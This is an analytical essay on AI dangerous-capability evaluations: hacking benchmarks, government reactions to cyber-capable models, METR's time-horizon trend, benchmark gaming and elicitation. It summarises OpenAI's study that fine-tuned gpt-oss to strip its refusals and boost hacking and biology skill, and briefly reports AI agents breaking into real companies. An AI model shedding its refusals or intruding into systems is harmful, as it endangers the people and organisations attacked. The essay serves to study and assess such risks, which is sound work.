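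Published tests gave little support for such a sharp distinction. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.5 completed the British institute's simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. That difference means almost nothing, because two models that each had a 25% chance of success on every run would still get different totals after ten runs about four times in five. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking tasks.

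On June 22 OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI faced far less pressure than Anthropic had, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* questioned what had really triggered the government's concern about Anthropic.

| Model | Hacking result | Who could use it | What US officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
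| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 simulated attacks | About 50 organisations at first | Warned banks and asked Anthropic not to widen access |
| GPT-5.5, April | 2 of 10 simulated attacks | The public, with safeguards | No known restriction |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | 83.8% on CyberGym for Mythos 5 | Selected partners for Mythos 5, the public for Fable 5 | Imposed export controls |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June | 85.6% on CyberGym | Vetted defenders | No known restriction |
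| GPT-5.6, June | "Mythos-like", according to a source | Approved partners, then the public | Asked for a staged release |

How the companies released their models partly explains this. OpenAI gave its less restricted cyber models only to vetted defenders, while Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to everyone. But Mythos 5 had gone only to selected partners, and the export controls covered it too. CyberGym may also not measure what worried officials, because it doesn't test whether outsiders can bypass a model's safeguards.

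Distrust of Anthropic probably mattered more. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign organisation that they said had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without any such threat. Officials also felt that Anthropic had brushed aside Amazon's warning, though the same source denied that the company had refused to fix the problem. Another source said the two sides "just speak in different languages".

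Axios partly answered the puzzle two days after raising it. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to government-approved partners at first. A source gave the model's "Mythos-like" capability as the reason, and said OpenAI had been consulting officials about it since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Department staff tested GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions and scheduled the public launch for July 9. A White House official denied having approved the release, saying companies needed no permission.

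Scores alone don't explain policy, since officials treated GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 differently despite their similar results. The quarrel with Anthropic doesn't explain everything either, because OpenAI had cooperated from the start and still wasn't free to release GPT-5.6 when it liked. The most likely explanation is that a reputation for Mythos-level hacking draws officials' attention to a model, and that trust, safeguards and complaints from other companies affect how harshly they respond. Officials may also have wanted to look consistent after coming down hard on Anthropic. The earlier hacking results still mattered to the June order, because a way past the model's safeguards would not have prompted a call to the Treasury secretary if the model had been harmless.

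Test results also helped opponents of restrictions. Restraint at home can look pointless when a test shows that a foreign rival has caught up. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that by the end of June, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models at hacking. Sacks was warning that limiting access to American models would undercut the strategy for winning the AI race.

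### From METR's trend to the vice president

METR's time-horizon trend reached policymakers indirectly, through *AI 2027*, a year-by-year forecast of AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published it on April 3, 2025, within weeks of METR's paper. According to *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a critical essay from later that year, the trend was the main input to the forecast's timeline, and millions of people had read, watched or heard the forecast, including the vice president of the United States. The California committee's analysis of SB 53 also cites *AI 2027*, in a footnote about how soon AI might match people at almost every mental task.

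A forecaster can use such a trend to estimate a date. METR suggested that an AI system might need a time horizon of about a month to do catastrophic harm to society. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly 200 times the 50-minute horizon of the best models in March 2025, so reaching it takes about 7.6 doublings. That would take about four and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about two and a half if it doubles every four months. A modest disagreement about the trend therefore moves the date by about two years.

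The essay casts doubt on whether the trend can support such forecasts at all. METR's original tests used precisely specified tasks that a computer could mostly check, and the essay argues that developers can train models to do unusually well on such tasks. It also questions whether time measures difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Some readers replied that an observed trend could predict well without a theory to explain it. An author of METR's paper also objected that the essay had understated how thoroughly METR checked whether its results applied to other tasks.

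The route shows that a measurement in a technical paper can reach the top of a government within months. There is much less evidence connecting it with restraint. The essay mentions the vice president only in passing and doesn't report what he concluded. According to Sacks, President Trump's declared strategy in mid-2025 was to win a global AI race by favouring innovation. Someone who believes that very powerful AI is only a few years away could see that as a reason to slow down or to get there first.

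### Public concern

Many people were worried about AI before most of these results existed. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material), which found 31% worried and 17% pessimistic, compared with 27% optimistic and 11% excited. People's concerns included jobs and the economy, national security and social stability. People can worry about losing their jobs without knowing how AI systems score on hacking tests, so test results cannot explain all of this concern, and perhaps not much of it.

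It is also hard to tell how much tests contributed to any later increase in worry. In April 2026, people could hear within a few days that a model was extraordinarily good at hacking, that its maker would not sell it to them, and that the Treasury secretary had summoned the heads of the big banks. Someone who became more worried that week might have been reacting to any of these. That summer, AI agents broke into real companies, which could alarm people who knew nothing about evaluations.

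An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers might randomly divide 4,000 adults into five groups of 800. Each group would read a different article, about a hacking test, an accident with an AI agent, a safety researcher's resignation, job losses, or something unrelated to AI, and then everyone would answer the same questions about AI risk and regulation. The margin of error on a difference between two groups this size is about 5 percentage points, so the experiment would detect a large effect but could easily miss a small one. The researchers should also repeat the questions a month later, because an article's effect may fade.

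Even a large effect on readers might barely change national opinion. Suppose the article about the hacking test made 10% of its readers newly worried, but only one adult in twenty read it. National concern would rise by half a percentage point. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would almost certainly miss the change. A striking test result could therefore still have affected the people who heard about it even if polls stayed flat. A jump of several points would probably have some other cause as well.

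## Whether developers train toward published tests of dangerous abilities

Scores on hacking tests rose very fast in 2025 and 2026. Critics of measurement expected this, because they think developers try to raise scores on any published test. But models were also getting better at software in general, and that alone would have raised their hacking scores.

### What targeting would look like

The clearest sign that a test has become a target is that a developer names it, or the ability it measures, as a training goal. Spending is another sign, such as buying thousands of practice tasks that resemble the test. Advertising a score is weaker evidence, because the company may have done nothing special to raise it.

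Test scores can sometimes suggest that a model was trained on material from a published test. Suppose a model scores 40% on a published hacking test and 40% on a held-out test of the same ability, with tasks of equal difficulty. Its successor scores 80% on the published test and 70% on the held-out one. General progress should raise both scores about equally, so the extra 10 points on the published test need another explanation. The developer may have trained the model on close copies of the published tasks, or the answers may have entered the training data by accident.

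Luck could also produce such a gap. If each test has 100 tasks, the difference between the two final scores has a margin of error of about 12 points. With 1,000 tasks each, the margin falls to about 4 points, and a 10-point gap would be hard to attribute to luck.

This comparison would miss a developer that used the published test to find and repair real weaknesses. Its model would improve on both tests, and the targeting would have caused part of the 30-point rise they share. So the lack of a gap doesn't show that the developer ignored the test. Developers' statements about their training are better evidence of whether they did.

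### Companies that trained for hacking skill

Anthropic has said openly that it worked to improve Claude's cybersecurity skills. According to its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude's hacking skills had until then been by-products of building a generally useful assistant. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small team worked on improving the model's ability to find flaws in code, patch them and test simulated networks for weaknesses. Anthropic says it deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware. In many areas of cybersecurity, Sonnet 4.5 did as well as or better than Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier.

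Anthropic's staff had tracked models' hacking abilities for several years and had recently noticed a shift. A criminal had used Claude to run a large extortion scheme, and teams in a government competition had used language models to find real flaws in software. Anthropic concluded that defenders must not fall behind, and set out to give Claude more of the skills they need. This is awkward for supporters of measurement, because evidence that an ability was dangerous led a developer to build more of it. But much of that evidence came from real attacks and a competition, so a company that had never run a hacking benchmark might have reached the same conclusion.

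A few months later, in February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said was the first it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. It was also the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that the company delayed full access for developers. OpenAI therefore increased the ability and restricted access to it in the same launch.

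The Chinese developer Z.ai is the most direct case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, specifically to find vulnerabilities by having the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, released in June, so all the improvement came from later training. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

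A rise of 30 points in two months suggests that a developer can increase a dangerous ability quickly if it tries. But eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also called some of the hacking gains "emergent", and the same round of training made the model much better at ordinary coding. Most of the rise may have come from practice at either finding flaws or programming.

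All three companies named an ability, not a test, as their goal. They had reasons to want that ability regardless of any benchmark, since security teams will pay for a model that finds flaws before attackers do. Their statements show that they deliberately trained for a dangerous skill, but not that they chose it because somebody was measuring it.

### The contest over CyberGym

Companies have heavily used two public hacking tests, Cybench and CyberGym. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. CyberGym consists of 1,507 old flaws in real software. For each flaw, the model gets a description and must write an input that crashes the flawed program but not the patched version.

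Anthropic used both tests to show what its work on Sonnet 4.5 had achieved. With ten attempts per challenge, the model solved 76.5% of Cybench, compared with 35.9% for the model Anthropic had released in February 2025. Anthropic wrote that tests made by outsiders help to ensure "that we are not simply teaching to our own tests". Outside tests provide this check only if nobody trains toward them either. Both tests also appear in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, so Anthropic used the same kind of result as a safety disclosure and as evidence of a better product.

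Cybench soon stopped being useful for comparing models. *Cybench*, a page of notes on a later Anthropic system card, reports scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, both with one attempt per challenge. Companies then had nothing to gain from further work on the test, and attention moved to CyberGym.

In June 2026 OpenAI launched the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The opening list of OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes the model by its record CyberGym score of 85.6%, up from 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder compared it with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had scored 83.8%, in the headline *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. Song (2026), in *GPT-5.5-Cyber gets a real benchmark*, congratulated OpenAI on its progress and described CyberGym as part of her group's new public observatory. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats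 now demand*, which looks like a draft of a sales page, also claims the top rank, calling the model behind the company's security products "number one on CyberGym".

This is advertising, and people were rewarding companies for raising a hazard score. But the lead they were celebrating, 1.8 points between GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5, amounts to about 27 tasks and is smaller than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 2.6 points. Differences in set-up can change scores far more. Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% when Anthropic limited it to $2 per task, and 66.7% when it got 30 attempts at a cost of about $45.

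By then, leading models were also close to the highest achievable score on CyberGym. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that about 5% of the tasks had descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, and said that the highest achievable score was probably below 95%. A model can also lose points by crashing the program through a flaw other than the one the testers intended. When Anthropic counted any crash as a success, leading models succeeded more than 95% of the time. A company that trained hard for the last few points might therefore mostly teach its model to guess which flaw the testers intended, which would hardly make the model more dangerous.

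Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 show how little the top CyberGym scores reveal. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the ExploitBench scores of its American rivals.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 ranks first on CyberGym, the better-known test, but trails by more than 20 points on ExploitBench, which is harder. Training toward CyberGym would produce this pattern, but so would CyberGym being too easy to separate strong models from very strong ones. Comparing the two scores can't settle which explanation is right, because ExploitBench is also public and developers could train toward it too.

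OpenAI's results suggest that it did not train GPT-5.5-Cyber narrowly for CyberGym. The model beat GPT-5.5 by less than 4 points on CyberGym, but by almost 14 on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, and by nearly 7 on a test of finding flaws in complex software. If OpenAI had tuned the model for CyberGym, scores on the harder tests should have improved less. Some of the gain may not be new skill, because OpenAI also made the model less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

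### Results on tests that developers could not see

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has made a comparison similar to the invented one, but for ordinary software work. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on a public test of repairing software, about 6 points below GPT-5.5's 81.0%. On a private test that CAISI had written, in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, about 36 points below GPT-5.5's 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse on the private test than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

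Z.ai would likely get this result if it had trained toward public coding tests. But the two tests involve different work, so GLM-5.2 may just be bad at rewriting programs. An American model, Opus 4.8, showed a similar but smaller effect, beating GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and losing to it by 17 on the private one.

GLM-5.2's hacking scores held up much better. CAISI concluded from public hacking tests that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), came to the same conclusion using AISI's own collection of short hacking tasks. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as the slightly older Opus 4.5. If training on public tests had badly inflated GLM-5.2's scores, it should have done worse on AISI's tasks.

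But Z.ai hadn't published any hacking scores for GLM-5.2, so it had less reason to inflate them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for hacking and advertised it with a CyberGym score, so the same comparison for that model would be a much better test of the critics' claim.

### Hacking skill as a by-product

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to hack as well as it does, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a developer could ignore every hacking test and still produce a model that is dangerously good at hacking.

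AISI's measurements fit this explanation. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares AISI's February estimate of the doubling time for hacking, 4.7 months, with the 4.2 months that METR's results imply for software, both at an 80% success rate. Hacking did not improve faster than software in general, as it should have if developers had made a special effort on it.

A weakness of this argument is that developers work very hard to improve models' software skills. If two abilities rise together, both might be by-products of general progress, or developers might be working to improve both.

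Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend that earlier models had followed since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Anthropic could have produced Mythos Preview's jump by training it specifically for hacking, but several details make that less likely.

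Along with hacking ability, general ability rose unusually fast in the period before Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's own index. Much of the jump in Epoch's index came from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which researchers released only after people had begun comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Anthropic can hardly have trained the model for tests that did not exist yet, although the software flaws used in those tests were already known, and some may have been described in the model's training data.

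In 2025 Anthropic said it was training Claude to find and patch flaws and was avoiding advanced exploitation, but Epoch found that Mythos Preview's clear advance was in exploitation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this advance as a primary reason for the model's limited release. Progress in finding flaws was harder to establish. When the maintainers of curl tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

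Deliberate training of the kind Anthropic described should have produced the opposite result. This evidence isn't conclusive, because good tests for finding flaws were scarce and Anthropic may have changed its training after 2025. Still, general progress probably explains most of the improvement up to Mythos Preview. The evidence of deliberate training is stronger for the models that followed, particularly GPT-5.5-Cyber and GLM-5.3, which their developers built or trained with security work in mind.

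### When a hazard score adds little as a target

If hacking ability mostly follows general ability, publishing a hacking score gives developers little new to aim at. Researchers can measure how closely scores on a given test follow general ability.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely the ranking of models on each safety test matched their ranking by general ability. To measure the general ability of 26 chat models, they combined each model's scores on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into the single number that best summarised them. This number captured about 71% of the variation between the models.

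One widely used test of alignment with human preferences correlated with general ability at 79%, and another at 62%. Ordinary tests of general ability correlated with one another at about 68% on average, so these two safety tests were barely distinguishable from them. A company could improve its safety score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when somebody presents such an improvement as progress on safety.

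The same reasoning applies to tests of dangerous abilities, but the worry is reversed. If a hacking test has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, then general ability accounts for about 81% (0.9²) of the variation in hacking scores between models. A company already spending billions of dollars to raise general ability will raise its models' hacking scores too, whether or not anyone publishes the test. If the correlation were 0.3, general ability would account for only 9% of the variation, and a published test might draw developers toward an ability they would otherwise have left alone.

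By this reasoning, testers should worry most about publishing scores for unusual abilities that don't improve along with general ability. A score that closely follows general ability can still be useful to officials, because they couldn't learn from a mathematics score that a model can take over a company network.

But correlations only describe how past models have varied, and a developer that trains specifically for one ability can break them. GLM-5.3's large gain on ExploitBench may be an example, though its general coding ability also rose.

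Biology tests could have the same double use. Developers have used LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical biology research, to assess biological risk. Its questions cover topics such as laboratory protocols and DNA sequences, which drug companies also care about. A LAB-Bench score in a product announcement would resemble the boasts about CyberGym. It would show that the company thought the skill would sell, but wouldn't by itself show that the company had trained for the test.

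### The worry about METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a much broader ability than CyberGym does, and some people who worry about AI find it more troubling as a possible target. The AI researcher Cole Wyeth thought time horizons were very useful for forecasting, but said they were close to the last thing he wanted AI companies to optimise. Models score higher by working independently for long periods on the kinds of task that would help AI systems improve themselves. Wyeth assumed that the companies already ran similar tests internally, but he worried that METR had made the measure famous and given them a number to compare themselves by.

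Thomas Kwa, who co-led the original study, replied in a personal capacity. He conceded that METR could hardly draw attention to time horizons during a boom without creating some hype, but he thought the project did far more good than harm. Like Christiano, he thought publication mainly informed outsiders, because companies already believed AI might soon improve itself and were openly aiming for that.

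He also said that if the main effect of the work were to draw investment toward self-improving AI, he would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models better agents, businesses to choose models by their time horizons, and company roadmaps, leaked or public, to set goals such as a 16-hour time horizon by the second quarter. He thought chip companies had been able to use Moore's law to plan for the next step, but that time horizons were much harder to plan around.

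METR had taken some precautions. It did not colour its graph by company or publish a leaderboard, and it discussed the risks at several points in the paper. It also kept many tasks private, though mostly to protect the quality of the test. Kwa knew of stronger measures, such as publishing less often, seeking less publicity or deliberately making a worse test. None appealed to him at the time, but he thought they might later.

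Kwa also thought METR was unlikely to push models past a point of danger in the near term, because models with more independence had misbehaved somewhat less than he expected. That reassurance is harder to accept after agents broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026.

A researcher at one of the leading AI companies also disagreed with Wyeth. The researcher thought outsiders exaggerated how much the companies cared about benchmarks, since an ordinary customer choosing between two models doesn't know or care about the results. The researcher said the company did care about long tasks, and AI research in particular, and had said so openly, but that METR's benchmark had no influence on this.

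An employee has an obvious interest in saying this, but the denial is plausible because the employee also admits that the company was deliberately working on the ability Wyeth feared. If the company chose that goal for its own reasons, METR's graph added little to the danger. But investors and job applicants, whom the researcher did not mention, may pay more attention to such graphs than customers do.

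### How easily a company could game it

A company that wanted a longer time horizon for its model could have got one quite cheaply. At the end of 2025, a critic counted 14 METR tasks that would take a person between one and four hours, the range in which the best models had advanced that year. One extra success would therefore raise a model's success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points. METR had also published a short description of what each task involved, and many were hacking contests or machine-learning problems. A company could have paid contractors to write similar tasks and trained its model on them.

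An older result shows how much a few tasks can affect a score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated time horizon was only 59 minutes, even though it succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took between one and two hours, because it failed all the tasks that took between two and four hours. There were only six of these longer tasks, and most were hacking contests. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been avoiding training in hacking at the time. If so, caution about one dangerous ability lowered a score that people read as a measure of general ability.

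The critic did not accuse any company of gaming the measure, and thought companies had other reasons to train on such tasks. This makes targeting very hard to detect, since training a model to hack because security teams will pay for it raises the model's time horizon in the same way as training it to score well on METR's graph.

Kwa accepted much of this in a January 2026 note for METR. The original study had about 170 tasks, and too few took longer than two hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He also pointed out that developers can train on any task that a program can score. To avoid overstating the models' abilities, METR would need tasks more realistic than those the companies train on, which is difficult for a small nonprofit.

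He stood by the long-run trend, which is reasonable. Gaming could easily distort a comparison between two models released the same month, since a few tasks might decide it, but it could not explain several years of growth in which the length of tasks models could do rose from seconds to hours.

A good held-out test would help show whether recent growth was inflated. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the host suggested setting aside a fifth of the tasks and checking whether results on the rest predicted results on that fifth. Rein, a METR researcher, replied that the held-out tasks would need to differ systematically from the others, and that METR had not tried this. METR had chosen software and AI research partly because developers were concentrating on them. That choice makes the results more relevant to the risks METR worries about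 but leaves few comparable abilities that developers have neglected.

### Kwa's predictions and what happened in 2026

Kwa's three signs are difficult to check because two of them would mostly happen in private. A company that asked METR for advice on building better agents would not announce it, and business contracts are confidential. METR's known work with developers in 2026, such as its assessment of Anthropic, was about risk. A roadmap with a time-horizon goal would be the easiest sign to spot, since many people would see it and one of them might leak it, but no such roadmap seems to have become public.

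Models reached about the level Kwa used as an example, and companies apparently didn't need a published goal to get them there. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

However, how long a model can work has become a selling point. CAISI cites Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.2, titled "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks", and Pulse 2.0's headline describes GPT-5.3-Codex as built for long-running work. Neither title mentions METR or a time horizon in hours. The companies are advertising the ability without the score, as the researcher's denial would suggest.

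METR could have influenced developers less directly, by changing what engineers thought was worth building. Kwa's predictions could miss this effect because it would not show up in a contract or a roadmap. Even the critic who showed how to game the measure was glad that METR had persuaded people in the field to care about long tasks instead of simple accuracy. But OpenAI and Z.ai could just as easily have learned from their customers that people want an agent they can leave to work for hours.

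## Whether methods for drawing out hidden abilities help build stronger systems

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI agent could do a small firm's accounts for a week. By Wednesday the agent has no record of what it did on Monday, so the tester gives it a file for notes, along with a calculator and an instruction to check its totals. The agent then finishes the week's accounts. A company that sells accounting software would make the same changes, because its customers would have the same problem. So although the tester only wanted to measure the model, the work has also produced a good part of a product.

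Some elicitation methods improve test scores more than they improve products. Giving a model extra attempts raises its score if any one of them succeeds, but it helps a customer only if somebody can tell which attempt was right. A programmer can often find out by running the program, but a patient given five different diagnoses can't tell which is correct. Training a model to stop refusing requests raises its score on tests of dangerous abilities, but it doesn't help a company whose finished product is supposed to refuse. Better tools, better scaffolds and training on long tasks usually improve both the score and the product.

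### How much elicitation adds

Some of the largest measured gains from elicitation come from SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real faults in open-source software. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study that reported 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the strongest model in a basic scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, possibly because scaffolds matter less for newer models, because scores are close to the maximum, or because scaffold builders need time to catch up with each new model.

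The institute also ran its own experiment on hacking tasks. Its staff spent two weeks improving one model's tools, instructions and scaffold, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best new scaffold also needed about 13% as many tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, to reach a 25% success rate. That second result would be valuable to a company selling AI services, because it could do the same work for about an eighth of the computing cost.

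In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' performance improves just from being allowed to work longer. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same plain scaffold, let them submit answers repeatedly, and raised the token limit well above what testers usually allow.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain |
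|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

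Gains on the two software tests were small, partly because testers already allow a lot of computing on them. That can't explain HealthBench, where allowing more than 600 times the usual limit made almost no difference. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

Part of the gain would never reach a customer, because someone who asks a question that nobody has answered before has no key to check the answers against. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. Even the 9 points overstate what a customer would gain, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the answers was correct.

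Hackers do get this feedback, because they can see whether they have broken in. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from large limits than older ones did, mostly by solving harder tasks. A tester who keeps the same small limit every year will therefore increasingly underestimate new models.

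METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its default scaffold and in the companies' own coding agents. Neither Anthropic's Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex seemed to give a longer time horizon than the default, though they might be expected to beat it easily if elicitation adds so much. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues instead that much of the recent progress in practical use came from these agents, and that METR misses it by testing models in its own scaffold.

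Both could be right. The model works alone on METR's tasks until it finishes, whereas much of a product's value may come from how it works with its user. Still, the result suggests that neither company would have learned much about long unsupervised tasks by copying METR's scaffold.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and train further. Tests of the released versions are therefore a poor measure of what a determined attacker could turn them into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this by training the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

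They first rewarded the model for complying with requests it would normally refuse, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser and, separately, to solve 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could use the browser. The model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat the earlier model o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. The two models were about equal on outside biology tests.

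The model hardly improved at hacking. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version of it completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, including having the model choose the best of several next steps, and none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. It failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

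OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily for general agent work, and training it to hack added little. This is some evidence against the worry that work on dangerous abilities teaches developers how to build stronger models. The methods had also mostly come from product development. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best internal training techniques, along with browsing data the company had collected to train Deep Research, its research assistant.

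The researchers published only an outline of the method and did not release the modified models. They thought the benefits of openness outweighed the little help an outline would give attackers. This seems reasonable, because the paper says that others had already removed the refusals from many open models.

OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High". On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other open models the same extra training, so those models could probably be made more dangerous than their scores suggested.

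Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing a model with what people can already download. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could reach a very dangerous level without any one of them looking like a big step.

It is also unclear what result would have stopped the release. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations. One urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. When outsiders don't know which scores would have blocked a release, a study that "contributed to" it is weak evidence of restraint.

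### Making a hazard in order to study it

The study resembles the ferret experiments with bird flu, in which scientists made a more dangerous virus to find out whether one was possible. But the flu researchers created something new, while OpenAI's modified model was mostly weaker than one the company already had. Anyone with enough money and skill could also have repeated OpenAI's experiment as soon as gpt-oss was released. And a virus can escape and spread by itself, but somebody would have had to steal the modified model.

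But OpenAI could not be sure of the result beforehand. If the training had worked much better, the company would have had to protect a dangerous model and the method that produced it. It would also have had a strong reason not to release gpt-oss, which is the argument for running such an experiment before an irreversible release.

UK AISI described two similar studies in October 2026. One looked at open protein models whose makers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training might undo it. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will protect people less. An agent that succeeds in such a test also produces a copy of the restricted tool.

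### What the benchmark grants paid for

Testers' elicitation work can also help developers when the same people do both jobs. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) drew this complaint for the grants it made after Cotra's survey. Its call for proposals opened in November 2023 and led to $25 million in grants for AI agent benchmarks. It refused proposals mainly about designing better agents, but expected some projects to improve agents incidentally.

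A critic on an online forum pointed out that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were building agents. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who described his goal as building intelligent agents. It also gave Carnegie Mellon a grant, listed at $547,452, for a benchmark of office work led by Graham Neubig, who had co-founded All Hands AI. That company was developing an open-source coding agent called OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands. The two grants made up about 6% of the $25 million.

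Max Nadeau had addressed this worry in the webinar that introduced the call. He said people who create a benchmark often have to put some effort into building a capable agent to show what existing models can do, but he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

One commenter, replying to the critic, thought it could be fine to pay people who do both helpful and harmful work to do more of the helpful kind. The commenter added that funders can judge a benchmark's quality fairly easily. The commenter worried that benchmarks give researchers something to aim at, especially as AI gets closer to having major effects. But the commenter thought that without these benchmarks, researchers would probably have aimed at others that served them just as well, while the public would have had nothing comparable to learn from. The commenter was still mildly sceptical of the grants, mostly because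 projects like these tend to be "kind of underwhelming".

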